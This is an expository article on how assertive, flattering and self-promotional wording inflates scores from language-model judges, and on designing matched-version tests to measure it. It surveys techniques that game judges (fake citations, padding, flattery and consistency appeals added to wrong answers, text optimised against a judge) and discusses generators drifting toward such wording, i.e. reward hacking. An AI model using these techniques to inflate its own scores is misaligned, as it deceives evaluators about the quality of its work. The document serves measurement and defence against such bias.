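# How persuasive and self-promotional wording changes the scores that language models give to ideas and artifacts

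## Language-model judges of ideas and environments, and the text they read

A language-model judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) used to score or rank work. The work may be an answer to a question, a paper, a proposal for an experiment, or the code for a small simulated world where another program will learn a skill. The judge receives text, usually with a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a number or a preference, often with a short explanation. The model that produces the work is called the generator, and in some systems the same model is also the judge.

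People use language models as judges when no quick, exact test exists. A program can check a sum against the correct answer or run code against a set of tests, but it can't do either for most open-ended work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name while comparing chat assistants. Most of its questions had no reference answer, rules for assessing the replies would have been extremely hard to write, and human raters were slow and expensive. An exact test of a research idea would require doing the research. Part of testing a training environment is easy, because the code either runs or crashes. But no workable formula captures whether a task is worth learning, so *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) asked a language model what people would find interesting.

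The number that comes back is a proxy score: it takes the place of the quality one cares about.

### One work at a time, or two

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), which takes n candidates and returns a result. In pointwise judging (n = 1), the judge scores a single item, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging (n = 2), it picks the better of two items, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it.

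Pointwise judging of a hundred ideas takes only 100 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, add that raters differ in how they map quality onto a scale, so one judge can give a six to work of the same quality that another gives an eight.

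Pairwise comparison needs no scale, but a preference for A over B cannot express that both are bad, as Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They can disagree with pointwise scores too. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the case of a judge that scores one text five and another four, but might not prefer the first when it sees them together. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes pairs with almost equal pointwise scores for which the judge still picks a winner, and often a different one on a repeat. Tripathi and colleagues argue that seeing two texts side by side amplifies small differences of tone or style, so the choice of format directly affects how much wording can influence the judge.

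Evaluations of research ideas often combine individual scoring with pairwise comparison. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score each idea separately for originality, feasibility and clarity, and used pairs only to assess how distinct a generator's ideas were from one another. A judge that sees only the idea has to rate its originality from memory, so they added a novelty judge that also reads related papers from a literature search.

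### A loop, step by step

Scores have larger consequences inside a loop, where they determine the generator's next input or how the generator itself changes. In a generic loop, the generator produces and describes a candidate, the judge scores it, and a program keeps or discards it. Accepted ideas or environments go into an archive that later rounds build on. The generator then receives some of the archive, or the judge's score or comments, and the next round begins.

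*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of this kind for simulated robots. A language model reads a handful of similar tasks from the archive, including some that a robot has learned and some that it failed to learn, and proposes a new one in plain language. A second step turns the proposal into Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code does not compile, the system returns the error message to the model, for up to five rounds. A judge then compares the new task, including its description and code, with the most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly different. If it is not, the system discards it. Otherwise, a robot trains on the task, which enters the archive as a success or, after several failed attempts, as a failure.

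The order of the steps varies. In this loop, the generator writes the description first and bases the code on it, but a generator could also write the code first and then explain it. Some loops feed very little back to the generator. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system meant to carry out research from idea to paper, in which the prompt for each new idea simply lists the ideas the generator has already produced.

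### Artifact, description and quality claim

The text a judge reads can contain three different things, which two invented examples help distinguish. The first example is a research idea about finding mislabeled photographs in a collection. The second is a game environment in which a robot must cross a river.

| | Research idea | Game environment |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The procedure: train two image classifiers, send the photographs on which they disagree to a person for relabelling, and compare the result with relabelling the same number at random | The code: a robot, a river, stones that sink four seconds after the robot steps on them, a reward for each metre gained, an end to the attempt when the robot falls in |
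| Description | A paragraph that summarises the procedure and its purpose | A sentence that explains that the robot must cross the river on sinking stones |
| Quality claim | An assertion that the method is new and practical, with a high self-assigned rating for novelty | An assertion that the code is correct and the task unlike any other in the archive |

The quality of the work depends only on the artifact. Deleting the claim of quality doesn't change the labels the photographs get or keep the robot from falling into the river.

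The description and the quality claim also need different checks. A reader can check a description against the artifact. If the code has no line that makes the stones sink, a description saying they sink is false, however modest its tone. A claim of novelty needs outside evidence, such as earlier papers or the rest of the archive, and a claim that the task is learnable needs a demonstration that a robot learns it. When the generator writes about its own work, both kinds of text are self-description. Self-praise is the part that asserts quality, correctness or compliance without showing it. For example, a sentence stating that the code passes its tests is self-praise even if it is true, whereas a log of the code passing them is evidence.

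Substance is what the work contains or does: its method, evidence, code or behaviour. Framing is wording that changes how the work comes across without changing its substance. Matched versions are texts with the same substance but different framing.

The artifact is easier to separate from its description in the river example than in the photographs example, because code exists apart from any description and can be run. An untested idea exists only in words, so the same paragraph serves as both artifact and description, and an editor who cuts what looks like decoration may cut a step of the method. Yu and colleagues convert ideas from different systems to a common format before judging them. This removes some of each generator's own presentation, though the conversion presumably adds some of its own.

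The idea prompt in *The AI Scientist* asks the generator to describe its idea and, in the same record, to rate it from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Whether these ratings have any effect depends on what reads them later. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside examination of the system, reports that the ratings seem arbitrary and that no later step uses them. The system also sets a separate true-or-false label for novelty after a literature search, and that label does affect what happens to the idea. Anyone inspecting such a loop can start by tracing which fields of the record reach the judge.

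### What goes into a score

A simple model covers most of what follows:

score = quality + framing effect + noise

Quality is the score the substance would earn from a judge that applied the criterion correctly. Nobody observes it directly. The framing effect is how much the wording changes the judge's average score while the substance stays fixed, and it can be negative. Noise is the remaining variation, which appears when the same judge scores the same text again or when someone adds a typo or a line break.

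Suppose, with invented numbers, that idea A has a quality of 6.5 and plain wording, while idea B has a quality of 6.0 and wording that adds 0.8 points to this judge's score. On average A scores 6.5 and B scores 6.8, so the judge ranks the worse idea higher. Asking the judge a hundred times instead of once averages out the noise and makes the wrong order look more certain. Katoch and colleagues point out that, for biased judges in general, more comparisons narrow the interval around the estimate without reducing the bias.

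Adding judges helps only where their biases differ. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses a similar sum, with a separate term for how far each judge departs from the panel's average, so any bias the whole panel shares is counted as part of the work's quality. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, likewise caution that the underlying preference in their model of pairwise verdicts is the panel's consensus, which may be wrong. Their model also splits the effect of a change in judging conditions, such as reversing the order of the two answers, into a part common to all judges and a part specific to each. A framing effect seems likely to split in the same way. It depends on both the judge and the text, so a figure measured on one judge may not hold for its replacement. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, observe that scores can change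 when a different model evaluates the same text.

The sum simplifies in at least two ways. First, it ignores that judges usually report whole numbers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) accounts for this with a continuous impression, equal to the latent quality plus noise, and a series of cut points that sort the impression into scores. In this model, a small framing effect may leave most scores unchanged and move only those of works near a cut point, and it cannot raise a score already at the top of the scale. Second, the sum treats wording as having the same effect on strong and weak work, an assumption that needs to be checked.

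A framing effect is not necessarily an error, because clear writing may deserve credit. The judge prompt in *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024) includes a separate clarity score for how well-articulated and easy to understand the idea is, and a better-written version should score higher on it. Clear prose can also justifiably raise other scores if it lets the judge see a step that muddled prose hides. Tripathi and colleagues call a feature a distractor for a given criterion if adding it doesn't change how well the work meets that criterion. A judge whose verdict changes anyway has made a mistake. By this test, a confident tone is a distractor for feasibility, and good paragraph order is a distractor for originality but not for clarity.

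### How a framing effect can reach the generator

The discussion so far has treated the generator as fixed, but a score can also change what a system produces. The framework paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) sorts these changes by whether the score alters the model's weights, the selection among its outputs, or the text it works from.

When developers train on the score, as in rubric-based training, they use it as a reward and adjust the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If some wording raises scores, training can make that wording more likely too, and the tendency remains wherever the model is used next.

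Selection does not change the generator's weights. A program samples several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, or adds every candidate the judge approves to an archive. Selection can only return what the generator already produces, but a larger batch is more likely to include a draft with wording that the judge overrates. If one draft in a hundred has such wording, a batch of ten independent drafts has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of a hundred has about a 63% chance.

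In the text route, the judge's comments or scores lead to a revision. A flaw introduced by revising a single draft stays in that draft, but a flaw introduced into a standing instruction, a set of examples or a memory that the generator reads every time spreads to all later work. An archive combines the selection and text routes, because the items that selection kept become the examples in the next prompt.

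Wahi traces the effects of one defective scorer, which rewards length and does not properly check correctness, through all three routes. Weight updates can make the model wordier, selection can keep the wordier candidates, and prompt revision can add an instruction to elaborate. None of these effects requires the optimizer to understand the defect.

A framing effect does not always change which outputs are selected. Wahi notes that a scorer which adds the same constant to every score ranks outputs exactly as true quality would, so selecting the best of a batch is unaffected. A loop that accepts anything above a fixed score would still accept more than it should. Selection can spread a kind of wording only if the candidates' wording differs in ways that affect the judge's scores. If the proxy score then rises but the quality it stands for does not, the result is reward hacking. Drift is a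 change in the generator's typical wording over rounds of training, selection or revision. It can occur without reward hacking, for instance when the writing becomes clearer.

Two questions remain for experiments. The first is whether framing changes the scores that language-model judges give when the substance stays the same, and by how much. The second is whether generators whose output is scored by such a judge drift toward the wording it scores higher, even without instructions to do so. If framing does change scores, this drift becomes more plausible but is not certain, since a generator may never produce the wording that its judge overrates, or the loop may not carry that wording into later rounds.

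## How to test whether wording alone moves a judge's score

Matched versions make the framing effect measurable because subtracting one score from the other cancels out their shared quality. The result is the framing effect plus noise, and averaging over many items reduces the noise.

It might seem simpler to sort existing ideas into confident and cautious ones and compare their average scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain why this fails for reward models, which score answers during training. Suppose the gloomier answers in a collection also contain more typos. A scorer that reacts only to typos will then appear to react to gloom. In the same way, confident papers may have stronger results. The quantity to estimate is causal:

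average effect = E[score of an item with the attribute − score of the same item without it]

Nothing but the attribute may differ between the two texts. Most of the work in a test goes into getting close to that condition.

### Choose items across the quality range

Wording may affect strong and weak work differently, so the test needs both. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 conference submissions, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 subject areas. For ideas that were never accepted or rejected, a few expert ratings can separate the strong from the weak. Items near the acceptance line are especially useful because a small change in score can change the decision.

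The judge's own scores are a poor basis for sorting the ideas. An idea that received a 3 was probably a little unlucky, and the bad luck won't repeat when the judge reads a new version. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, low scores tend to rise and high scores tend to fall even if wording has no effect. Anyone who still wants to sort by the judge's score can use one set of judgments for sorting and a fresh set for the comparison.

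### Write assertive, cautious and neutral versions

Each item needs an assertive version, a cautious version and a neutral paraphrase. The paraphrase should change about as much of the wording as the other two versions, but keep the original's level of confidence. The same rewriter should produce all three from the original, under the same rules.

The smallest change is to insert a cue, such as one sentence that claims novelty. Every other word stays the same, so there is little room to dispute that the substance is unchanged. But an insertion adds length, and any extra sentence might affect the score, whatever it says. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) controlled for this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. When they tested whether notes about a writer's identity sway judges, they also added a note with a neutral identity, "software engineer", to measure the effect of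 adding any note at all.

A full rewrite spreads the change through the text, which is closer to how real authors differ, but it alters many features at once. After full rewrites, Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran a program that used word lists to add or remove hedges (words that soften a claim) and boosters (words that stress certainty), so that they could study each separately.

A full rewrite can be strict or free. In a strict rewrite, every sentence has a counterpart that makes the same claim, so a missing step is easy to spot. However, strict rewrites exclude framing that works across sentences, such as which result comes first. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses freer rewrites of whole papers, which capture this framing but make it easier for the content to change too. For a one-paragraph idea, a strict rewrite seems the better default.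 Freer rewrites make sense as a second test if the generator's real outputs vary in emphasis.

#### Why the original is not a sufficient control

A rewriter that makes a text more assertive may also fix its typos and smooth its sentences, so any of these changes could explain a higher score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points. The rewriter had also seen an AI review of the paper, so this figure doesn't estimate the effect of a neutral paraphrase. Still, the effect is large enough that a similar gain from an assertive rewrite shouldn't be credited to confidence without a control, such as a neutral paraphrase.

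The error can also be in the opposite direction. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the model Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average of 5.29 out of 10, the assertive versions 4.74 and the cautious ones 4.52. Assertive wording appears to lower the score by 0.55 when compared with the originals, but to raise it by 0.22 when compared with the cautious versions. Something about rewriting, apart from confidence, seems to have lowered both rewritten versions' scores. One possible cause is that the rewriter was told to delete references to appendices. The originals also vary in how many hedges and boosters they contain, so they aren't a neutral baseline for confidence.

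Reber and colleagues propose rewriting twice. For example, the rewriter makes a cautious original assertive, then makes that assertive text cautious again. Both new texts have passed through the rewriter, so side effects such as corrected typos appear in both and cancel on average when their scores are compared. The proof assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute being tested. A rewriter that shortens a text whenever it makes it assertive violates the first assumption. Using a neutral paraphrase instead depends on similar assumptions, but it is easier to explain, and each version passes through the rewriter exactly once.

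The judge should not rewrite the texts it scores, because judges can favour text that resembles their own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that this self-preference grew when the judge paraphrased the competing answer, although the experimenters had expected it to shrink.

#### Why both directions matter

Testing both assertive and cautious versions of the original matters because a judge might lower scores for caution without raising them for added confidence. A test with only assertive versions would miss that penalty. Using both also helps separate the effect of confidence from side effects of rewriting. If both versions score 0.3 higher than the original, confidence is an unlikely explanation. Confidence is a much more likely explanation if one version gains 0.3 and the other loses 0.3.

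The two changes are rarely the same size, however. The original papers used by Macharla Vasu and colleagues had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the assertive versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. Boosters went from 1.9 per thousand words to 3.2 in the assertive versions and 0.7 in the cautious ones. The cautious versions therefore differed much more from the originals. A score gap between the assertive and cautious versions may mostly reflect the added hedging, so counts like these should be reported with the scores.

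### Check that the substance is the same

Much of this check is exact for a generated environment, because versions with identical code files behave the same way. The tester then only has to confirm that each version's description still accurately describes the code.

Before rewriting an idea, the tester can list its steps, numbers, comparisons and stated limits. A reader who doesn't know the purpose of each version then checks every version against the list and notes anything that appears in only one. If one version fails, the tester should repair or drop all versions of that idea together so that the groups still contain the same ideas.

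Automatic checks take less work but more easily miss changes in content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared rewritten passages with the originals using embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, and found average similarities of 0.997 to 0.999. Vocabulary overlap was almost as high. These scores rule out wholesale changes, but a paper with one altered result would probably score just as high.

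The experimenters also used AlignScore, which automatically measures whether one text supports the statements in another. The assertive versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. When they removed hedges and boosters before the comparison, the cautious versions scored 0.935, so part of the apparent loss of content came from the hedges.

Whether an automatic check is wrong to flag a hedge depends on the sentence. Hedging a prediction can leave the plan as it was, but a hedge that turns a measured improvement into a possible one changes what the text reports. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their rewriter to vary expressed confidence while keeping each claim's scope and evidence. That is the right distinction, but a rewriter can fail to follow it, so a person should read the flagged sentences.

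### Hold length fixed or vary it separately

Hedges add words, so cautious versions tend to be longer. One solution is to keep every version within, say, 5% of the neutral paraphrase's word count. The other is to vary length and confidence independently by writing four versions: neutral and short, neutral and long, assertive and short, and assertive and long. This takes more work, but it measures the effects of length and confidence separately and shows whether they reinforce each other.

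The extra words in a long version must add no information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested filler and completeness separately. When one answer in a pair contained filler, the preference for the longer answer ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In pairs where one answer was cut short, making the longer one more complete, all five judges usually chose the complete answer, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00. Combining the two kinds of pair into a single length-preference score would make it impossible to tell whether a judge favors filler or completeness.

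### Judge every version several times

Pointwise judging measures the effect in points, so it suits a loop with a fixed acceptance score. Pairwise judging can detect smaller effects, but a judge that compares two matched versions directly and can't declare a tie has to pick a winner when neither is better. A slight but consistent preference then makes one version win nearly every comparison, and the effect looks larger than it is. A more informative pairwise test compares each version with the same rival of known quality and counts how often the winner changes. The rival should appear first in half of the comparisons, because many judges favour whichever item is in a particular position.

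The test should normally use the same judging method, pointwise or pairwise, as the system being tested. If a loop accepts ideas by pointwise score, a pairwise result doesn't show how many extra ideas the loop will accept because of their wording.

Single judgments are noisy. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each of six models review ten papers ten times. The standard deviation between a model's scores for the same paper ranged from 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 to 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When judgments are repeated, the tester first averages the scores for each version of an item, then subtracts one average from the other. The number of ideas determines the uncertainty about ideas in general, because five judgments each of 100 ideas are not 500 independent observations.

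### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A tester has 100 ideas, and a judge scores each version once on a ten-point scale. The assertive versions score 0.4 points above the originals on average, and the 100 paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average is

1.5 / √100 = 0.15

and the 95% interval is 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about 0.11 to 0.69. It excludes zero.

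Pairing two wordings of the same idea makes a small effect easier to detect. If single scores vary between ideas with a standard deviation of 2, comparing 100 assertively worded ideas with 100 different plainly worded ones would give a standard error of about 0.28, so a gain of 0.4 would not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

Then the neutral paraphrases come back 0.25 points above the originals. Only 0.15 is left for assertiveness. If all three sets of differences have the same spread, the results are:

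| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive minus original | 0.40 | 0.11 to 0.69 |
| Neutral minus original | 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.54 |
| Assertive minus neutral | 0.15 | −0.14 to 0.44 |

Only the last row tests the claim that assertiveness matters and paraphrasing doesn't, and it doesn't support that claim. It isn't enough that the first interval excludes zero and the second doesn't. The last row doesn't show that assertiveness is harmless either, because its interval also includes an effect of 0.4.

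Judging each version several times reduces the noise. Suppose the judge's scores for one text have a standard deviation of 0.9. The noise in a difference between two single scores then has a variance of 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. The total variance of the differences is 1.5² = 2.25, so 0.63 comes from real variation in how ideas respond to the wording. Five judgments of each version cut the noise variance to 0.32 and narrow the last interval to about −0.04 to 0.34. Even with unlimited judgments, the interval would still include zero. With single judgments, the tester would need nearly 800 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15.

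#### Count the changed decisions

Suppose the loop accepts ideas that score at least 6. Of the 100 ideas, 12 pass only in the assertive version and 7 only in the neutral one. The decision changes for 19% of ideas, and assertive wording adds a net 5 acceptances. By a sign test, 19 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 36% of the time, so the imbalance is weak evidence that assertive wording raises acceptance.

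The total of 19 also needs a baseline. If the judge scores the same neutral texts again and 15 decisions change, most of the 19 flips would have happened without any change in wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found balanced flips when they compared writing styles associated with native and non-native English. GLM4.7 accepted 12.0% of papers only in the first style and 12.2% only in the second. Almost a quarter of the decisions changed, with no sign that the judge preferred either style.

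#### Check that the test can detect a bias

A result near zero could mean that wording doesn't affect the judge's scores or that the test is too weak to detect the effect. To find out which, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to bias the judges by instructing them to give weight to style. Without the instruction, on 126 papers, GPT-5.5 scored the native-style version higher 1.2 times as often as the other version. With the instruction, the ratio rose to 6.8. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 0.8 to 4.3. For GLM4.7, it did not rise (1.1 without the instruction, 1.0 with it), so that model's null result is harder to interpret. The model may not have followed the instruction, or the two styles may have been too similar for it to distinguish.

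### CALM, an early general test

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built CALM, the first widely reused instrument of this kind. It covers twelve biases and needs no human raters. For most of them, the judge sees a question with a better and a worse answer and picks one, then chooses again after CALM changes one thing. To test for authority bias, a language model invents a book, web address or quotation and attaches it to the worse answer as a source. To test for verbosity bias, the language model lengthens the worse answer without improving it. In both tests, an unbiased judge should still pick the better answer.

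The robustness rate (RR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. The consistency rate (CR) is the share that stay the same when the judge simply receives the original prompt again. Ye and colleagues report the two side by side. Lukassen and colleagues later combined them into an excess:

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

This is the share of verdicts that change beyond what repetition alone would change. Applied to the rates that Ye and colleagues published for six judges of 2024, it gives the following, in percent of verdicts:

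| Judge | Changed after fake citation | Changed on repetition | Excess | Changed after padding | Changed on repetition | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8 | 9.4 | 24.4 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.4 | 14.4 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude-3.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
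| Qwen2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 0.6 | 11.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed 15% of its verdicts when a fake citation was added and 14% when it repeated the judgment without one. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives an estimated citation effect of 1 percentage point. This estimate is rough because the citation test used 150 items and the repetition rate comes from a larger set. Subtraction can also understate the bias of an inconsistent judge, because a chance change sometimes undoes a change caused by the cue.

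The citation and padding columns aren't directly comparable either, because the two tests used different collections of answers. Ye and colleagues suggest that judges were easier to sway on the collection used for the citation test because its answers were closer to each other in quality.

These figures are now out of date, and so is part of the design. CALM always showed the better answer first, which makes a judge that favors the first answer look accurate. It added padding and citations only to the worse answer, so the test can catch a judge that rewards them but not one that penalizes them.

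Lukassen and colleagues fixed both problems in October 2026, in a study mainly about models that return probabilities instead of text. They shuffled the order, added the cues to the better answer as well, and tested five language-model judges from 2026 and two from 2024. They count a judge as biased only if the whole 95% interval for the excess is above 5 percentage points. By this rule, padding biased none of the five newer judges when added to the worse answer but all five when added to the better one, so these judges appear to mark padding down. Of the two older judges, one was biased by padding on the worse answer and neither by padding on the better one. Fake citations still biased three of the five newer judges when added to the worse answer, and all five when added to the better one.

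Other recent results are mixed, partly because they measure different things. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports verbosity bias below 0.011 on a standard set of chat questions for all 21 judges it covers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) finds that several of the twelve kinds of bias it covers are still common in strong judges. Reported robustness to length on one set of texts is therefore a weak reason to skip the test on another.

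CALM also doesn't measure how many points authority and verbosity move a score, because its tests for them are pairwise and count only changed winners.

### When confidence is information

Hedged writing can be a reasonable ground for a lower score. Researchers who know that their result is fragile may write more cautiously, so caution could predict weaker work among ordinary papers. In a matched test, the experimenter assigns the tone, so tone gives no information about the item's quality. The test shows that the judge uses tone, but not whether doing so makes its scores more or less accurate on natural texts.

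One way to test whether wording alone moves a judge's score is to use items with known answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a confidence test in which the wrong answer has assertive wording and the correct one tentative wording. A judge that follows tone will make mistakes, but a judge that doesn't know the subject will too, so the test needs a baseline in which both answers have neutral wording. A third version can give the assertive wording to the correct answer and the tentative wording to the wrong one. If accuracy is above the baseline in this version and below it in the original, the judge is relying on tone. If accuracy is the same in all three, the judge is probably relying on the content.

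For work that reports evidence, the tester can vary the evidence as well as the tone. For example, a method could succeed in nine of ten trials in one version and in two of ten in another, with each result written once assertively and once cautiously. A score difference between the two results is correct because the evidence differs. The tester then checks whether the effect of tone depends on the result. A judge that scores reports on accuracy should favor caution when the method succeeded twice and has less reason to favor it when the method succeeded nine times. A judge that adds the same bonus for assertiveness in both cases is rewarding the tone itself.

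Even if tone predicts quality in ordinary papers, it does so only while authors' confidence depends on what they know. If a generator sounds equally certain about everything, its tone no longer predicts quality, but a judge calibrated on human papers would still rely on it. The tester can check for this by getting independent quality ratings of the generator's unedited outputs and measuring whether the more confident ones are better.

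Untested ideas are harder to use in these tests because nobody knows yet whether they work, but their novelty can be partly checked. A tester can collect some ideas that already appear in earlier papers and others for which a careful search finds no precedent, then write each idea with and without a confident claim that it is new. The claim is false for the first group and at least defensible for the second. If it raises the novelty score equally in both groups, the judge is rewarding the claim regardless of whether it is true.

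## Authority, flattery, confidence and length in short graded answers

Short answers to questions with known solutions are the easiest material for matched versions because the experimenter already knows which answers are right. If added wording raises the score of a wrong answer, the judge has made an error, and the higher score is hard to attribute to better writing. This is especially clear in mathematics, where a confident tone doesn't make a mistaken solution any less wrong.

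Some of the earliest tests concerned length. Zheng and colleagues (2023) padded chat answers with repeated material, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusted a popular benchmark to account for answer length. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of fabricated references. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how judges treat hedged answers. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added seven kinds of persuasion, including flattery, to wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

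### Seven appeals added to wrong mathematics

Hwang and colleagues took up to 100 questions from each of five mathematics benchmarks and all 40 from a sixth, AMC, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with deliberate errors of calculation, logic or notation, and people checked that the reasoning could be followed. Fourteen language models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive addition that left the mathematics unchanged. These judges were four OpenAI models, six Qwen models and four Llama models.

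The table covers Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, the four judges that the paper discusses in most detail. Four judges and six benchmarks give 24 combinations for each technique. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published results.

| Technique | What the added text did | Combinations where the score rose | Average change where it rose | Average change over all 24 | Average for GPT-4o |
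|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claimed that the judge had approved similar work | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | Asked the judge to repay the writer's effort | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Identity | Claimed that approval suited the judge's role | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% | about 0 |
| Authority | Claimed that an expert had checked the solution | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% | −1.0% |
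| Flattery | Praised the judge's ability | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Majority | Claimed that most people agreed | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity | Pleaded difficult circumstances | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% | −1.8% |

Hwang and colleagues report that scores rose by up to 8% on average, with Consistency the strongest technique. The 8% figure is the average for one combination, GPT-3.5-turbo on AMC with Consistency, where the score rose from 3.88 to 4.19 on the five-point scale. The change was larger for another of the 14 judges, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that raised its average score for AMC solutions from 3.07 to 4.69 when the solutions claimed an expert's approval.

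The published averages by technique leave out every case in which the score stayed the same or fell, so they overstate the typical effect. The Majority technique's average is positive when those cases are left out but negative over all 24 combinations. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable, and at least one technique did raise at least one score for each judge. But GPT-4o gave lower scores in 28 of its 42 combinations of technique and benchmark.

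The experiment had no neutral sentence of similar length as a control, and the paper reports no significance tests. The average change of 0.4% for flattery could therefore be noise or the effect of adding any sentence. The larger differences between techniques are harder to explain in these ways. Every technique added text, yet on average GPT-4o lowered scores for claims of majority support and raised them for claims that it had approved similar work, so the content of the added text must have mattered.

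The scores before any persuasion are a bigger concern. GPT-4o gave these wrong solutions averages between 2.6 and 3.3 out of 5, and GPT-3.5-turbo gave them between 3.9 and 4.4. Some credit is fair, because the instructions also mentioned clarity and completeness. Still, a judge that gives wrong solutions an average of 4.4 is barely penalizing their errors, and persuasive wording can raise that average by at most 0.6.

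#### Larger judges, combined techniques and pairs

Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. For the five sizes of Qwen 2.5, the average effect of Consistency was 3.7% with 1 billion parameters, 8.5% with 3 billion, 7.9% with 7 billion, 2.4% with 14 billion and 4.0% with 72 billion. Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores in more cases than Llama 3.1 8B did, and GPT-4o raised its scores in more cases than GPT-4o mini did. Hwang and colleagues suggest that more capable models may respond more because they understand persuasive language better, but the experiment doesn't test this.

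Combining techniques had a larger effect. On Qwen 2.5 14B, Consistency and Identity together raised scores by an average of 7.8%, ranging from 5.8% to 10.6% across benchmarks. This was more than the sum of their separate averages, 2.4% and 1.5%. However, a combined version contains more added text, and the paper gives figures only for the ten most effective of the 21 possible pairs. Text optimised against a particular judge can raise scores more than fixed additions can. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) reports gains of 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale.

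For the pairwise test, Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions to each of 100 questions, in both orders. Without persuasion, the first set of solutions won 36% of comparisons, the second won 41%, and 23% were ties. When the first set carried a Consistency appeal, it won 42%, the second won 40.5%, and 17.5% were ties. On balance, the appeal turned ties into wins and hardly reduced the second set's wins. Hwang and colleagues report a higher win rate for six of the seven techniques. With 100 questions and gains of about five points, though, each result is uncertain on its own.

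### Appeals to authority and invented references

An invented reference, which appears to give the judge something to look up, seems to sway current judges more than a claim that an expert approved the answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested such references on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common falsehoods. Each question had a right and a wrong answer. A language model added fabricated citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is close to guessing.

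The test lacks a baseline with unaltered answers, so the judges may have made some of these errors anyway. They probably would have avoided most of them, because in a second test from the same study the three judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8%. That test also drew 500 questions from TruthfulQA but changed the answers' confidence instead, so the judges can evidently identify most of the correct answers. It is unclear how much of the damage comes from the citations and how much from the jargon around them, but the test by Lukassen and colleagues showed that citations alone can be enough to sway some newer judges.

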